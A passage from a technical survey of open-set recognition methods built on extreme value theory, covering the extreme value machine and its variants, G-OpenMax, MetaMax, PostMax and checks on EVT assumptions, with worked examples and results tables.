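The greedy algorithm can start with the cat at 1. That leaves the cats at 3 and 6 uncovered, so it adds both and stops with three extreme vectors. Rudd and colleagues expect outliers to join the set "very late, if at all". But when every example has to be covered, an outlier that no other example covers, like the cat at 6, must stay. Only a cap on the number of extreme vectors would remove it.

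Lowering ς shrinks the model. At ς = 0.03, the cat at 3 covers all five positions and could represent the class alone. But with θ = 0.3, its accepted radius is 2.13, so the EVM would reject the training cats at 0 and 6. Setting ς no lower than θ prevents this when k = 1, since each training example then has a Ψ of at least θ from some extreme vector. Rudd and colleagues used ς = 0.5 in their main experiments and searched for θ between 0.05 and 0.3 on ImageNet.

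On the letter data described below, with no unknown classes, the full model was 96% accurate. Keeping 50% or 40% of the examples gave comparable accuracy, and keeping 10% gave 92%. To reach a fixed size, the developer can search for the right ς by bisection, which requires solving the set-cover problem several times.

The computation needed for the reduction grows with the square of the class size. Each Weibull fit takes a bounded time, because the software caps the number of iterations, but computing the distances takes a lot of time. The first stage of the ImageNet experiment has 64,817 training images in 50 classes, which gives about four billion distances between images of different classes. The computation is easy to split across processors. Search trees can also find the η nearest neighbours without computing every distance, though usually not for cosine distance, which isn't a proper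 metric.

### Adding examples and classes

Adding a class to an ordinary network classifier means changing its output layer and retraining. The EVM can add classes with a smaller update, using fixed features. Rudd and colleagues fit the new examples against the existing extreme vectors and the rest of the new batch, then run the reduction over the old extreme vectors and the new examples together.

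A new class can also make old fits out of date. Suppose horses are added as a new class, and one of them is at distance 3 from the cat in the first example. It replaces the neighbour at 5.4 in the cat's tail, and the fit changes to λ ≈ 1.7 and κ ≈ 3.7. For a query at distance 2, Ψ falls from 0.37 to about 0.16. A horse at distance 6 would not change the fit, because all five neighbours in the tail are closer.

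Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*, turn this observation into an update rule. They store the largest distance in each tail and refit an extreme vector only if a new example of another class falls inside that distance. As long as the developer doesn't discard any examples, the result is identical to full retraining. How much work it saves depends on the batch and the tail size, as their test on handwritten digits shows:

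| Tail size | Refits needed, batches of 5 new examples | Batches of 25 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 5 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 9.6% | 21% |
| η = 25 | 2.4% | 11% | 33% | 58% |
| η = 100 | 8.9% | 33% | 72% | 93% |
| η = 250 | 20% | 60% | 93% | 99.5% |

The rule saves almost no time when batches are large and tails are long, because nearly every fit changes. In a face recognition test with η = 75, however, it cut average training time by a factor of 28. Learning the last group of people took 0.7 seconds instead of 27.

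Koch and colleagues also replace the set-cover reduction with one that keeps at most a fixed number of examples per class. It adds up the inclusion probabilities that each example gives to the others and keeps the example with the highest total. Before choosing the next example, it lowers the totals of those that cover the chosen one, so that it doesn't mostly keep near-duplicates from the centre of the class. This method needs no bisection and ran about four times as fast as the original reduction.

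### The letter and ImageNet experiments

Rudd and colleagues first tested the EVM on the letter protocol from the SVM work, repeating it with 20 random choices of the known letters. Each letter is described by 16 numbers. The researchers used Euclidean distance, η = 75 and k = 4, and set θ with the same openness formula, which gave about 0.07 in the full test.

The W-SVM had a slightly higher F-measure than the EVM, which beat the other methods, including a nearest-neighbour classifier and a calibrated SVM. The EVM's main advantage was that it stored about a tenth as many vectors as either SVM, relative to the size of the training set. The SVMs stored more vectors than there were training examples because one example can be a support vector for several classes.

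The supplement to *The Extreme Value Machine* tests whether the fitted shapes matter by fixing κ at 1 or 2 for every example. Open-set performance on the letters was very poor in both cases. With κ = 2, Ψ has the same form as the Gaussian kernel of an SVM, so the result suggests that a standard kernel couldn't replace the fitted Ψ. Some of the loss may come from the threshold, however, and a fixed κ might have done better with its own θ. At θ = 0.07 and the same λ, the acceptance radius around an example is 2.66λ with κ = 1, 1.63λ with κ = 2, and only 1.10λ with κ = 10.

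The ImageNet experiment combined two tests, recognizing unknown classes and adding new ones. It started with 50 known classes and added 50 at a time up to 200. At each stage, the test images came from the known classes and from 0 to 200 unknown ones. The features were the 4,096 values from a late layer of AlexNet.

The baseline was nearest non-outlier (NNO), the earlier method by Bendale and Boult that applies a distance threshold around class means. The EVM scored much higher than NNO in accuracy and F-measure at every stage. A third method, based on kernel density estimates, had processed fewer than 40 examples after 24 hours, and Rudd and colleagues estimated that it would need 18 years to finish.

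Rudd and colleagues used cosine distance for the EVM, which did poorly with Euclidean distance, and Euclidean distance for NNO, which rejected nearly everything with cosine distance. Their results therefore show that the EVM is better than one method built on class means, but not how much of the gain comes from the Weibull fits. Testing a plain threshold on the cosine distance to the nearest training example would have helped to separate the effect of the Weibull fits from that of the distance.

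The model was also large:

| Known classes | Training images so far | Extreme vectors | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64,817 | 16,309 | 25% |
| 100 | 129,395 | 35,213 | 27% |
| 150 | 194,217 | 52,489 | 27% |
| 200 | 255,224 | 74,845 | 29% |

At four bytes per number, the final set of extreme vectors takes about 1.2 gigabytes, whereas a method with one mean per class stores 200 vectors. Validation selected a tail size of 33,998, more than half of the roughly 63,500 examples of other classes available to each first-stage fit. It is hard to regard so many examples as extreme values, so the margin theorem gives this fit little support, however well it performed.

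### Later versions on deep features

The clustering-based version, C-EVM, is designed to shrink the training set before fitting. It groups the examples of each class with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, and fits the EVM to the cluster centres. James Henrydoss developed it for his dissertation on detecting network intrusions, according to his UCCS page. *Incremental Open Set Intrusion Recognition Using Extreme Value Machine* (Henrydoss, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) had already applied the original EVM to the same problem.

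Clustering doesn't guarantee a smaller model. Koch and colleagues compared the versions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The features came from EfficientNet-B6, a much newer network than AlexNet. They started with two known classes and added one at a time until there were 50, with the other 50 unknown. DBSCAN reduced the data by only about 3%, and the C-EVM had 2,294 extreme vectors and almost the same results as the ordinary EVM.

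Koch and colleagues report that the incremental EVM, with ten extreme vectors per class (500 in all), improved the recognition rate by about 12% over the original. The gain appeared when the system was allowed to accept 10% or 1% of unknown inputs, but at 0.1% all the methods performed about equally. Classifying the test set took 2.4 seconds instead of 14.7. The smaller model can be more accurate because the budget leaves out outliers that set cover has to keep.

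The advantage didn't carry over to every task. On historical handwriting, with only four training pages per writer, reducing each writer to one extreme vector brought no improvement. The incremental C-EVM without any reduction performed about as well as a nearest-neighbour method that compares the distances to the two closest classes, and both beat the ordinary EVM. The nearest-neighbour method compares a query with its local surroundings, as the EVM does, but achieved this result without a Weibull fit.

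The EVM has a stronger result in face recognition. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) enrolled 602 people with three photographs each and used deep features from a face network. The known unknown classes were 1,070 other people, and one photograph of each was a negative example in training. Another 4,096 people appeared only at test time.

A threshold on cosine similarity worked well when everyone was enrolled but poorly with strangers. Linear discriminant analysis, which learns a projection that separates the training classes, rejected the known unknown people very well but not the new ones. The EVM handled both groups about equally well. However, Günther and colleagues chose its settings on the same test photographs they used for the open-set comparison. This favours the EVM over plain cosine similarity, which has no settings to tune.

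One of those settings was the multiplier on the distances, which Günther and colleagues raised from 0.5 to 0.7. This makes every λ 1.4 times as large and leaves κ unchanged. Because κ varies between examples, the change can alter how inputs rank. If κ were the same for every example, it would only have the same effect as lowering θ. With large multipliers, many strangers got a Ψ of 1 for someone enrolled, which left no usable threshold for low false alarm rates.

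Negative examples from known unknown classes suit the EVM because it can include them in the tails it fits without modelling them as a separate class. *LORD* (Koch, Riess and Köhler, 2023) tested this and two related strategies. When the test included the known unknown classes used in training, the correct classification rate rose by up to 17.6% on CIFAR-100, at a false positive rate of 10%, and by up to 30.6% on one face dataset, at a much lower false positive rate. When the test included only truly unknown classes, the gains were generally smaller, and there was no gain on that face dataset.

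The same work also made artificial negatives by averaging the features of two examples from different classes, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. These points lie roughly midway between the two examples, so the nearest negatives are about half as far away as before and the margins shrink. On CIFAR-100, this improved the EVM's AUROC for unknown classes at least as much as real negative examples did.

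### A class far from all the others

The EVM derives the width of a class's region from the positions of the other known classes. Vignotto and Engelke consider this the method's most important weakness, because a class far from the others gets a wide region for no good reason.

In the earlier classifier with 199 kinds of vehicle and one animal, the dog, suppose the vehicle classes are about 4 apart, so that a typical λ is 2, while the dogs are 100 from the nearest vehicle and have λ = 50. Suppose also that κ is 3 for every sample. A wolf 20 from the nearest dog then gets Ψ = exp(−0.4³) = 0.94, while a van 3 from the nearest training van gets 0.03. Any θ that accepts the van also accepts the wolf, even if the training dogs all lie within 1 of each other.

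The data don't justify treating the wolf this way, because the distance from dogs to vehicles indicates only where the vehicles are, not where other animals are. OpenMax doesn't have this particular problem, because its fit for the dog class would depend only on how far dogs lie from their own mean. Adding artificial negatives between the classes would reduce the dogs' λ, but λ would still be proportional to the dogs' distance from the vehicles.

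Vignotto and Engelke demonstrated the failure in a simulation with two-dimensional data. The 600 training points came from three known classes, each with a normal distribution. The 800 test points included a fourth, unknown class that was well separated from the known classes but closer to one of them than the other two known classes were. The EVM's AUROC was 0.853, even though the task was easy. Two classifiers that do not use the gaps between known classes scored 0.997 and 0.999.

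This constructed example doesn't show how often real features are arranged this way. Bisgin and colleagues found that the EVM performed poorly in their large image tests, and they suspect a related cause. The EVM needs the known classes to indicate where unknown inputs will fall, which they think may be too strong a requirement in general.

### The GPD and GEV classifiers

Vignotto and Engelke's alternatives pool all the known classes and test only whether a query could have come from the pool, so a separate classifier must assign the class.

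The GPD classifier looks at how the distances from the query to the training data behave near zero. If the query lies inside the data, there are training points at ever smaller distances. If it lies outside, the distances stop at some positive minimum. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the η smallest distances from the query to the training examples, d₁ to d_η, and the next one, d_(η+1).
2. Estimate the tail index as the average of ln(d_i/d_(η+1)) over the η distances.
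3. Multiply the estimate by the number of features p. The product should be near −1 inside the data and near 0 outside. If it is above a threshold, reject the query.
4. Otherwise compute the radius r = d_(η+1)·η^ξ, where ξ is the estimate from step 2. Reject the query if r is above a second threshold.

The radius r is the estimated size of a ball around the query that holds a share 1/n of the known distribution, where n is the number of training examples. Take two features and η = 4, with these queries:

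| Query | Five smallest distances | p × ξ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the data | 0.50, 0.71, 0.87, 1.00, 1.12 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Outside | 10.5, 10.7, 10.9, 11.0, 11.1 | −0.06 | 10.7 |

The first test rejects the outside query, but it depends only on ratios of distances, so a query whose distances are twenty times those of the inside query would pass. The second test would reject that query because its r would be about 12.7.

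To set the two thresholds, Vignotto and Engelke run the algorithm on each training example as though it were new. They then pick values that together reject at most a chosen share of the training data, such as 5%.

The GEV classifier is simpler and doesn't require choosing η. It records each training example's distance to its nearest neighbour in the pool and fits a reversed Weibull to the negated distances. It then rejects a query if, under the fit, fewer than, say, 5% of known examples would be at least as far from their nearest neighbour as the query is from its own.

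For this classifier, the fit affects only where the threshold falls. The fitted probability always decreases with distance, so ranking queries by it is the same as ranking them by distance to the nearest training example. Plain nearest-neighbour distance therefore has the same AUROC of 0.999 in the simulation. The comparison is strong evidence against the EVM's way of scaling distances in this setting, but not evidence that an extreme value fit improves the ranking.

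On the letter protocol, the GPD classifier with η = 22 had the best F-measure. The GEV classifier was competitive with the EVM, and all three beat a one-class SVM, even though Vignotto and Engelke tuned it using unknown examples. All the methods again shared one value of θ, so the ranking has the same weakness as in the PI-SVM tests.

The other test on real data used 21 clinical measurements per patient, with healthy people as the known class and 250 people with thyroid disease as the unknown class. The EVM could not be used because there was only one known class.

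| AUROC | EVM | GPD classifier | GEV classifier | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.853 | 0.997 | 0.999 | – |
| Thyroid disease | – | 0.931 | 0.897 | 0.912 |

The GPD classifier's lead over the SVM is small. Vignotto and Engelke reported its best result from five tail sizes, and they also chose the SVM's settings to give the best result. The GEV classifier, which had nothing to tune, came last.

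If the classes are pooled and one is much more spread out than the rest, a single distance threshold will reject too many of its members or accept too much around the compact classes. Vignotto and Engelke suggest fitting a separate classifier to each class in that case and rejecting a query only if all of them reject it. Both of their methods also have to keep the whole training set, since they have no counterpart to extreme vectors. They compute fewer distances per query than the EVM if a fast neighbour search is available. Such searches are harder on deep image features, and Vignotto and Engelke left tests on those features to future work.

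## Fitting tails to scores other than distance from the class mean

OpenMax fits Weibull distributions to distances from a class mean, and the extreme value machine fits them to gaps between classes. Any other number that a network computes for its training examples also has a tail that can be fitted, and developers have tried several, including the reconstruction errors of networks that learn to reproduce their input. The four methods below build on OpenMax or the earlier SVM methods.

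### Training on synthetic unknown images

In OpenMax, the logit of the unknown class consists of what the method removes from the known classes, and no training example affects it directly. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, give the network a real output for unknown inputs and generate the training images for it. Their method, G-OpenMax, works like this:

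1. Train an ordinary network on the K known classes.
2. Train a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) on the same images. Its generator turns random noise and a vector naming a class into an image, while a second network learns to tell these images from real ones.
3. Give the generator vectors that mix several classes, with random weights that add up to one.
4. Label each resulting image with the class that has the largest weight, and run it through the ordinary network. Keep the image only if the network's answer differs from this label.
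5. Train a new network on K + 1 classes, using the kept images as the extra class.
6. Apply OpenMax to the new network, with a mean activation vector (MAV) and a Weibull fit for the extra class too.

Step 4 discards images that still look like a known class. For instance, if a mixture is mostly "3" and the network classifies it as a 3, it would be a bad example of an unknown digit.

The recalibration also changes in the pseudocode, which no longer adds the amounts removed from the known logits to the unknown class, because that class has its own logit. An input that resembles neither the known classes nor the synthetic images therefore doesn't gain a high unknown logit. Its leading logits shrink and the probabilities become more even, so the system has to reject it with the threshold ε on the highest probability.

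Ge and colleagues tested G-OpenMax on handwritten digits from MNIST, with six known and four unknown classes, and on handwritten symbols from HASYv2, with 60 known and 35 unknown classes. It had a higher F-measure than OpenMax on both. With the best threshold for each method, it also identified nearly 10 percentage points more of the unknown images. This gain is weaker evidence than the F-measure, since a method can identify more unknown images by rejecting more inputs of every kind.

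The gain on the symbols was smaller than Ge and colleagues had expected given the larger variety of classes. They had trouble training a generator on 60 classes at once, so they trained it repeatedly on random groups of 20, and even people struggled to understand some of the resulting images. They also repeated Bendale and Boult's experiment on ImageNet photographs and found no obvious improvement over OpenMax. Some mixtures of classes were unrealistic blends of colours and shapes, and others looked like a single class. Ge and colleagues suggest that ImageNet classes share too few features for their mixtures to look like plausible new objects.

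The digit experiment was also close to ideal for this approach. Ge and colleagues assume that unknown classes share properties with the known ones, and they exclude test objects from other datasets. When they trained the generator on the digits 2 to 7, it produced images resembling 8s and 9s, so the new network's training data included images very similar to the classes it was supposed to reject as unknown.

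### A separate sigmoid network for each class

Softmax training does little to lower the logits of wrong classes once the right class is well ahead. Suppose a picture of a dog has logits of 12 for dog, 6 for cat and 5 for horse. The gradient that lowers the cat logit is proportional to the probability of "cat", which is only 0.002, so training barely teaches the network that the picture doesn't look like a cat.

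*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (Jang and Kim, 2020) replaces the softmax layer with a small network for each class. All these networks receive the same deep features, and each has a single sigmoid output, s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit. Training pushes s towards 1 for members of the class and towards 0 for everything else. A cat logit of 6 gives s = 0.998, so training on the picture of the dog pushes that logit down about 400 times as hard as it did with softmax.

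The rejection rule closely follows the W-SVM, without its one-class model and with sigmoid scores instead of SVM scores. The Weibull describes the lowest match scores, those of the class's own training examples. Fitting another Weibull to the negated values of the highest non-match scores gives the reversed Weibull. This yields two probabilities:

P₊(s) = 1 − exp(−((s − τ₊)/λ₊)^κ₊)

P₋(s) = exp(−((−s − τ₋)/λ₋)^κ₋)

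P₊ is the estimated probability that the input is a member of the class, and P₋ is the estimated probability that it is not a non-member. The system picks the class with the highest product P₊P₋ and rejects the input if that product is below θ.

Take a class with τ₊ = 0.4 and τ₋ = −0.8, so the fitted match scores start at 0.4 and the fitted non-match scores end at 0.8. With both scales at 0.3 and both shapes at 2, the rule gives:

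| Sigmoid score s | P₊ | P₋ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 |

Both factors rise with s, so for any one class the rule amounts to requiring a minimum sigmoid score, as it did for the PI-SVM. The two fits determine that minimum and how scores from different classes compare. Jang and Kim choose θ and the share of scores in the tails by withholding some known classes and treating them as unknown.

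They also prove that the open-space risk can be zero, but this guarantee is limited because their definition of open space covers only points that score lower than the known training examples, with a small margin. A point with a very high score is therefore outside open space, however far it lies from the training data. Scores inside the small networks can rise without limit in some directions, so the accepted region can be unbounded.

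Jang and Kim compared their method with OpenMax, G-OpenMax, another method that generates synthetic unknown images, and deep open classification (DOC). DOC also uses sigmoid outputs, but it has a single output layer and sets each class's threshold with a Gaussian distribution. They measured performance by F-measure on three image collections:

- **Handwritten characters (EMNIST).** With 5 to 30 of the 47 classes known, both sigmoid methods beat all the softmax methods in every test. The one-vs-rest networks pulled ahead of DOC as the proportion of unknown classes grew.
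- **Faces (LFW).** With 12 known people, the one-vs-rest networks did much better than the others when there were few unknown people. DOC was slightly ahead once unknown people outnumbered known ones by more than three to one.
- **Small photographs (CIFAR-100).** With 40 known classes, the softmax methods were slightly better when there were 5 or 10 unknown classes. The one-vs-rest networks were clearly better with more.

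Much of the advantage may come from one-vs-rest training rather than the Weibull fits. DOC, which uses no extreme value fit, also beat OpenMax on the characters and the faces. Jang and Kim also clustered the learned features and measured how differently known and unknown classes were spread over the clusters. Even before any Weibull fit, the difference was significantly larger with one-vs-rest networks than with softmax on all three datasets. Their comparison doesn't include a plain threshold on the same sigmoid scores, which would have shown how much the Weibull fits add.

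### Non-match activations instead of class means

*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) keeps the ordinary softmax network but drops the class means. It starts from the observation that OpenMax gets only one distance from each training image. In a network with K classes, the same image also provides K − 1 non-match activations, which are the logits of the wrong classes. Using these activations requires no MAV and no choice of distance measure.

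To fit the model for class j:

1. Collect the logits of the class's correctly classified training images.
2. Remove each image's logit for class j itself.
3. Pool all the remaining logits.
4. Fit a Weibull to the η highest with libMR's FitHigh function.

For a new input, MetaMax proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the classes by logit and leave the top class unchanged.
2. For each class i from rank 2 to rank α, compute F_i(v_i), the value of its Weibull distribution function at its own logit.
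3. Multiply the logit by 1 − ((α − i)/α)·F_i(v_i).
4. Add up the removed amounts to get the unknown logit.
5. Apply softmax, and reject the input if the unknown class has the highest probability.

The pseudocode has the exponential 1 − F in place of F, the misprint that OpenMax has, while the text specifies the distribution function.

Consider a network with six known classes, α = 6, and a fit with τ = 4, λ = 2 and κ = 2 for every class. An image with logits 12, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 has no runner-up above 4, so every F is zero and MetaMax accepts the image. An image with logits 8, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 5 has unusually high runners-up:

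| Rank | Logit | F | Weight | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.89 | 4/6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.89 | 3/6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.63 | 2/6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.63 | 1/6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The unknown logit is 9.2, higher than the top class's 8. MetaMax gives the unknown class a probability of 0.74 and rejects the image. With the formula as printed, the unknown logit would be 2.0 and MetaMax would accept the image.

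In OpenMax, the runners-up could wrongly outweigh the correct class, and in MetaMax they are the only classes that contribute to the unknown logit. As a result, MetaMax with the printed weights can't reject an input whose top logit is positive unless α is at least 5. The weights from rank 2 to rank α add up to (α − 1)(α − 2)/(2α), which is 0.75 for α = 4 and 1.2 for α = 5, and the unknown logit can't exceed the top logit multiplied by this sum.

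MetaMax accepts the earlier fooling image, with logits of 10, −5 and −8, because its second-highest logit is low. It mainly rejects inputs with high logits for several classes, and these tend to have a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). For example, the image rejected in the table has an MSP of 0.49.

MetaMax also fits its models to different logits from the ones it later tests. The model for "dog" describes the cat and horse logits of dog pictures, but MetaMax uses it to judge the dog logit of a picture when the network ranks another class first. Fitting the model to the dog logits of cat and horse pictures would match this use better. The mismatch may have little effect if wrong classes have similar logits throughout the network.

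Pooling K − 1 logits per image enlarges the sample from which the tail comes, but the extra data help less than one would expect from the count. The fit still uses only η values, and several of these may come from the same image.

Lyu and colleagues compared the F-measures of OpenMax and MetaMax on three networks. They trained on six random classes of the digit collections MNIST and SVHN and the photograph collection CIFAR-10, leaving four classes unknown, and on 20 of TinyImageNet's 200 classes. Each cell gives OpenMax first and MetaMax second, averaged over five runs for the DenseNet results:

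| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.758, 0.813 | 0.815, 0.846 | 0.669, 0.711 | 0.627, 0.683 |
| ResNet | 0.735, 0.801 | 0.828, 0.854 | 0.654, 0.696 | 0.618, 0.669 |
| VGGNet | 0.695, 0.752 | 0.793, 0.817 | 0.607, 0.654 | 0.583, 0.618 |

MetaMax scores higher in all twelve comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.066. Plain softmax scores lower than both, between 0.496 and 0.684, but this baseline apparently couldn't reject anything. Its curve for the unknown class lies on the diagonal, as it would for an uninformative score. The experiments therefore don't show whether MetaMax beats a threshold on MSP, the most important comparison for a method that relies on the runners-up.

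Lyu and colleagues also report AUROC values of 0.997 on MNIST, 0.977 on SVHN, 0.938 on CIFAR-10 and 0.846 on TinyImageNet, higher than most methods in their comparison. They plot a separate curve for every class, including the known ones, so their AUROC may be an average over these curves. If so, it isn't comparable with the usual AUROC, which measures how well a method separates known inputs from unknown ones.

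### Dividing the largest logit by the feature length

In the digit network of Dhamija and colleagues, unknown inputs had shorter deep features than known inputs. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that unknown inputs had longer features in networks trained on ImageNet. Their example uses a large image transformer, ViT-H, and a single ImageNet class. It compares 20 images of that class with 100 images that the network wrongly assigned to it, 20 from each of five unknown collections. The last column below multiplies the two averages to roughly estimate the original logit.

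| Images | Average feature length | Average logit divided by length | Approximate logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | 3.48 | 2.64 | 9.2 |
| Textures | 5.50 | 1.49 | 8.2 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 5.42 | 1.84 | 10.0 |
| Places (scenes) | 5.41 | 1.78 | 9.6 |
| Other ImageNet classes, easy | 5.26 | 1.79 | 9.4 |
| Other ImageNet classes, hard | 5.92 | 1.63 | 9.6 |

Known and unknown images have about the same logits, so the maximum logit can't separate them. Dividing by the feature length gives the known images clearly higher values.

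The reason becomes visible when the logit is written as a product. Leaving out bias terms, the logit of class c is

z_c = ‖φ‖ · ‖W_c‖ · cos(a_c)

where ‖φ‖ is the feature length, ‖W_c‖ is the length of the class's weight vector, and a_c is the angle between the two vectors. An unknown image can reach a high logit with long features that point only roughly in the class's direction. Dividing by ‖φ‖ leaves ‖W_c‖·cos(a_c), which depends on the direction alone.

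Cruz and colleagues found that unknown images strongly activate features that stay low for members of the class, and that these scattered responses add up to a high score. They hypothesize that this happens more easily in networks with many classes, because random features are then more likely to activate one of them. *COSTARR* later describes PostMax's rationale as an observation without a compelling explanation.

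PostMax, the method that Cruz and colleagues built on this finding in 2024, has three steps:

1. For every training image that the network classifies correctly, compute ℓ, the largest logit divided by the feature length.
2. Fit one generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to these values, pooled across all classes.
3. For a new input, compute ℓ and the GPD's distribution function at ℓ. Reject the input if the result is below θ.

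The fit uses every correctly classified training image, so the developer doesn't have to choose a tail size. The output is the estimated share of known images that score below the new input. A typical known image therefore gets about 0.5, and the output isn't the probability that the input is known.

Cruz and colleagues chose θ using 10,000 known images and about 9,800 images from the hard ImageNet classes as known unknowns. They then applied the same θ to other unknown images and measured the share of all inputs that the system handled correctly, which they call operational open-set accuracy (OOSA). The next table gives their results for Hiera-H, an image transformer from Meta, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes known.

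| Unknown images | AUROC: PostMax | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: maximum logit | OOSA: PostMax | OOSA: MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| NINCO (checked by hand for known objects) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.864 | 0.814 |
| Places | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.785 | 0.754 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.795 | 0.758 |
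| Textures | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.764 | 0.756 |
| Other ImageNet classes, easy | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.740 |

PostMax performed best on every collection and with the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2-H. It also beat two recent out-of-distribution detectors. Cruz and colleagues left OpenMax and the extreme value machine out of the comparison because they consider both methods much worse.

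The improvement is smaller once a threshold is applied. On NINCO, PostMax raised AUROC by 0.04 but OOSA by only 0.001, and with another network, ConvNeXt-L, MSP had a slightly higher OOSA, 0.701 to 0.698. PostMax trailed MSP most clearly when Cruz and colleagues swapped the two groups of ImageNet classes, choosing θ with the easy ones and testing on the hard ones. On Hiera-H, its OOSA was then 0.634, compared with 0.673 for MSP. PostMax still had the higher AUROC, 0.77 to 0.73, so it ranked the images better, but its threshold carried over less well to the hard classes. A developer who expects unknown objects to resemble known ones should choose θ with similar objects.

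Dividing by feature length can also be wrong. If unknown inputs have shorter features, as in the digit network, the length helps distinguish them, and dividing removes that information. Cruz and colleagues recommend checking for this first and multiplying by the length instead if necessary.

van den Bergh and colleagues changed the formula when they re-implemented PostMax for their 2026 comparison. They divide by ‖φ‖ + 1, because dividing by a length below 1 makes a logit larger instead of smaller. Such short features occurred consistently in networks whose training had used known unknown examples to control feature length, but not in the others.

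The added 1 multiplies the original score by ‖φ‖/(‖φ‖ + 1). This factor is 0.17 for a length of 0.2, so very short features now get a low score. For the average lengths of 3.48 and 5.50 in the ViT-H example, it is 0.78 and 0.85, which reduces the advantage of the known images only slightly. Van den Bergh and colleagues report that the change did no harm in networks with ordinary feature lengths. It didn't make PostMax work well in large networks trained to control feature length, and neither did multiplying by the length.

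### Score, training and distribution

Most of these methods changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the extreme value fit contributed to their results. Ge and colleagues came closest to separating the parts by also testing their retrained network with a plain softmax threshold. On digits, with all four unknown classes present, this version did about as well as OpenMax, so the synthetic images alone helped about as much as the Weibull fits. For PostMax, the gains in AUROC come from the division, since the GPD's distribution function doesn't reorder the scores.

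| Method | Score in the fit | Training | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | Distance from the class mean | Unchanged | One Weibull per class |
| G-OpenMax | Distance from the class mean | Adds a class of synthetic images | One Weibull per class, including the synthetic one |
| One-vs-rest networks | Sigmoid scores of members and non-members | Replaces softmax with a sigmoid network per class | A Weibull and a reversed Weibull per class |
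| MetaMax | Logits of the wrong classes | Unchanged | One Weibull per class |
| PostMax | Largest logit divided by feature length | Unchanged | One GPD for all classes |

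## Checking whether extreme value theory applies to the distances

OpenMax, the extreme value machine (EVM) and most of their variants cite a limit theorem as the reason for fitting a Weibull. The limit theorems for maxima and exceedances apply only under these conditions:

- The values are independent draws from one distribution.
- The rescaled maxima have a limit.
- The fit uses values far enough out in the tail for the limit to be a good approximation.

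A developer can check how well the distances in a particular network meet them.

### Independence and a common distribution

Distances from a class mean come from different training images, so they are usually close to independent. Duplicates are the main exception. If a developer adds five altered copies of each photograph to the training set, the 20 largest distances may come from only four photographs. Meivar and Avidan analyze a similar case in image search, where clusters of c near-duplicates leave the expected number of images above a given score unchanged but multiply the variance of that number by about c. By the same reasoning, 20 distances in clusters of five carry about as much information as four independent ones. Removing duplicates before fitting avoids the problem.

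A class can meet the condition that all draws come from one distribution even if it contains several groups, such as baseballs on desks and baseballs in play. Random images of the class are still draws from one mixed distribution, and the group with the widest spread supplies most of the tail.

The EVM measures distances to several other classes, often with a fixed number of examples from each, so its draws aren't identically distributed. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem for maxima to such cases. The limit is still a generalized extreme value distribution if no single draw dominates the maximum and large random subsets of the draws behave like the whole set. A photograph that appears in the training set under two labels would violate the first condition, because its copy is always the nearest example of another class.

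The most serious violation occurs when new images of a class lie further from its mean than the training images do. Even a Weibull that fits the training distances perfectly can then be wrong for every new input. If there are enough held-out images of the known classes, fitting the Weibull to their distances instead solves this problem.

### Which limit the largest distances have

Most smooth distributions have a limiting distribution for their maxima, but some distributions, such as the Poisson, do not. The practical questions are which type of limit to expect and how far out in the tail it becomes accurate.

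Suppose the features of a class follow a normal distribution around the class mean, with standard deviation s in each of p directions. The density of the distance d is then proportional to d^(p−1)·exp(−d²/(2s²)), and for a high threshold u,

P(d > u + y | d > u) ≈ (1 + y/u)^(p−2) · exp(−uy/s² − y²/(2s²))

We measure the exceedance in units of s²/u by writing y = t·s²/u. The exponential becomes exp(−t − t²s²/(2u²)), and the factor in front becomes (1 + ts²/u²)^(p−2). As u grows, the second term in the exponent vanishes and the factor tends to 1, which leaves e^(−t). The exceedances are therefore exponential in the limit, so the tail index ξ is zero and the maximum has a Gumbel limit. If the spread differs between directions, the directions with the largest spread dominate the tail, and the limit is still Gumbel. With many features, the typical distance is about s√p, and a threshold only slightly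 above it needs a larger scale than s²/u.

An exponential distribution that starts at u is also a Weibull distribution with τ = u and κ = 1, so OpenMax's ordinary Weibull can match the limit for Gaussian features exactly.

Features with other distributions give other limits. If a class filled a ball of radius R evenly, then P(d > R − y) = 1 − (1 − y/R)^p, which is about py/R for small y, so the tail would end at R and have ξ = −1. If the distances followed a power law, ξ would be positive.

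A fit at a finite threshold doesn't find the limiting ξ exactly. Let h(x) be the density at x divided by P(X > x). For a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), 1/h is a straight line, σ_u + ξy, so its slope is ξ. For any other distribution, the slope of 1/h at the threshold shows roughly which ξ a fit there would give:

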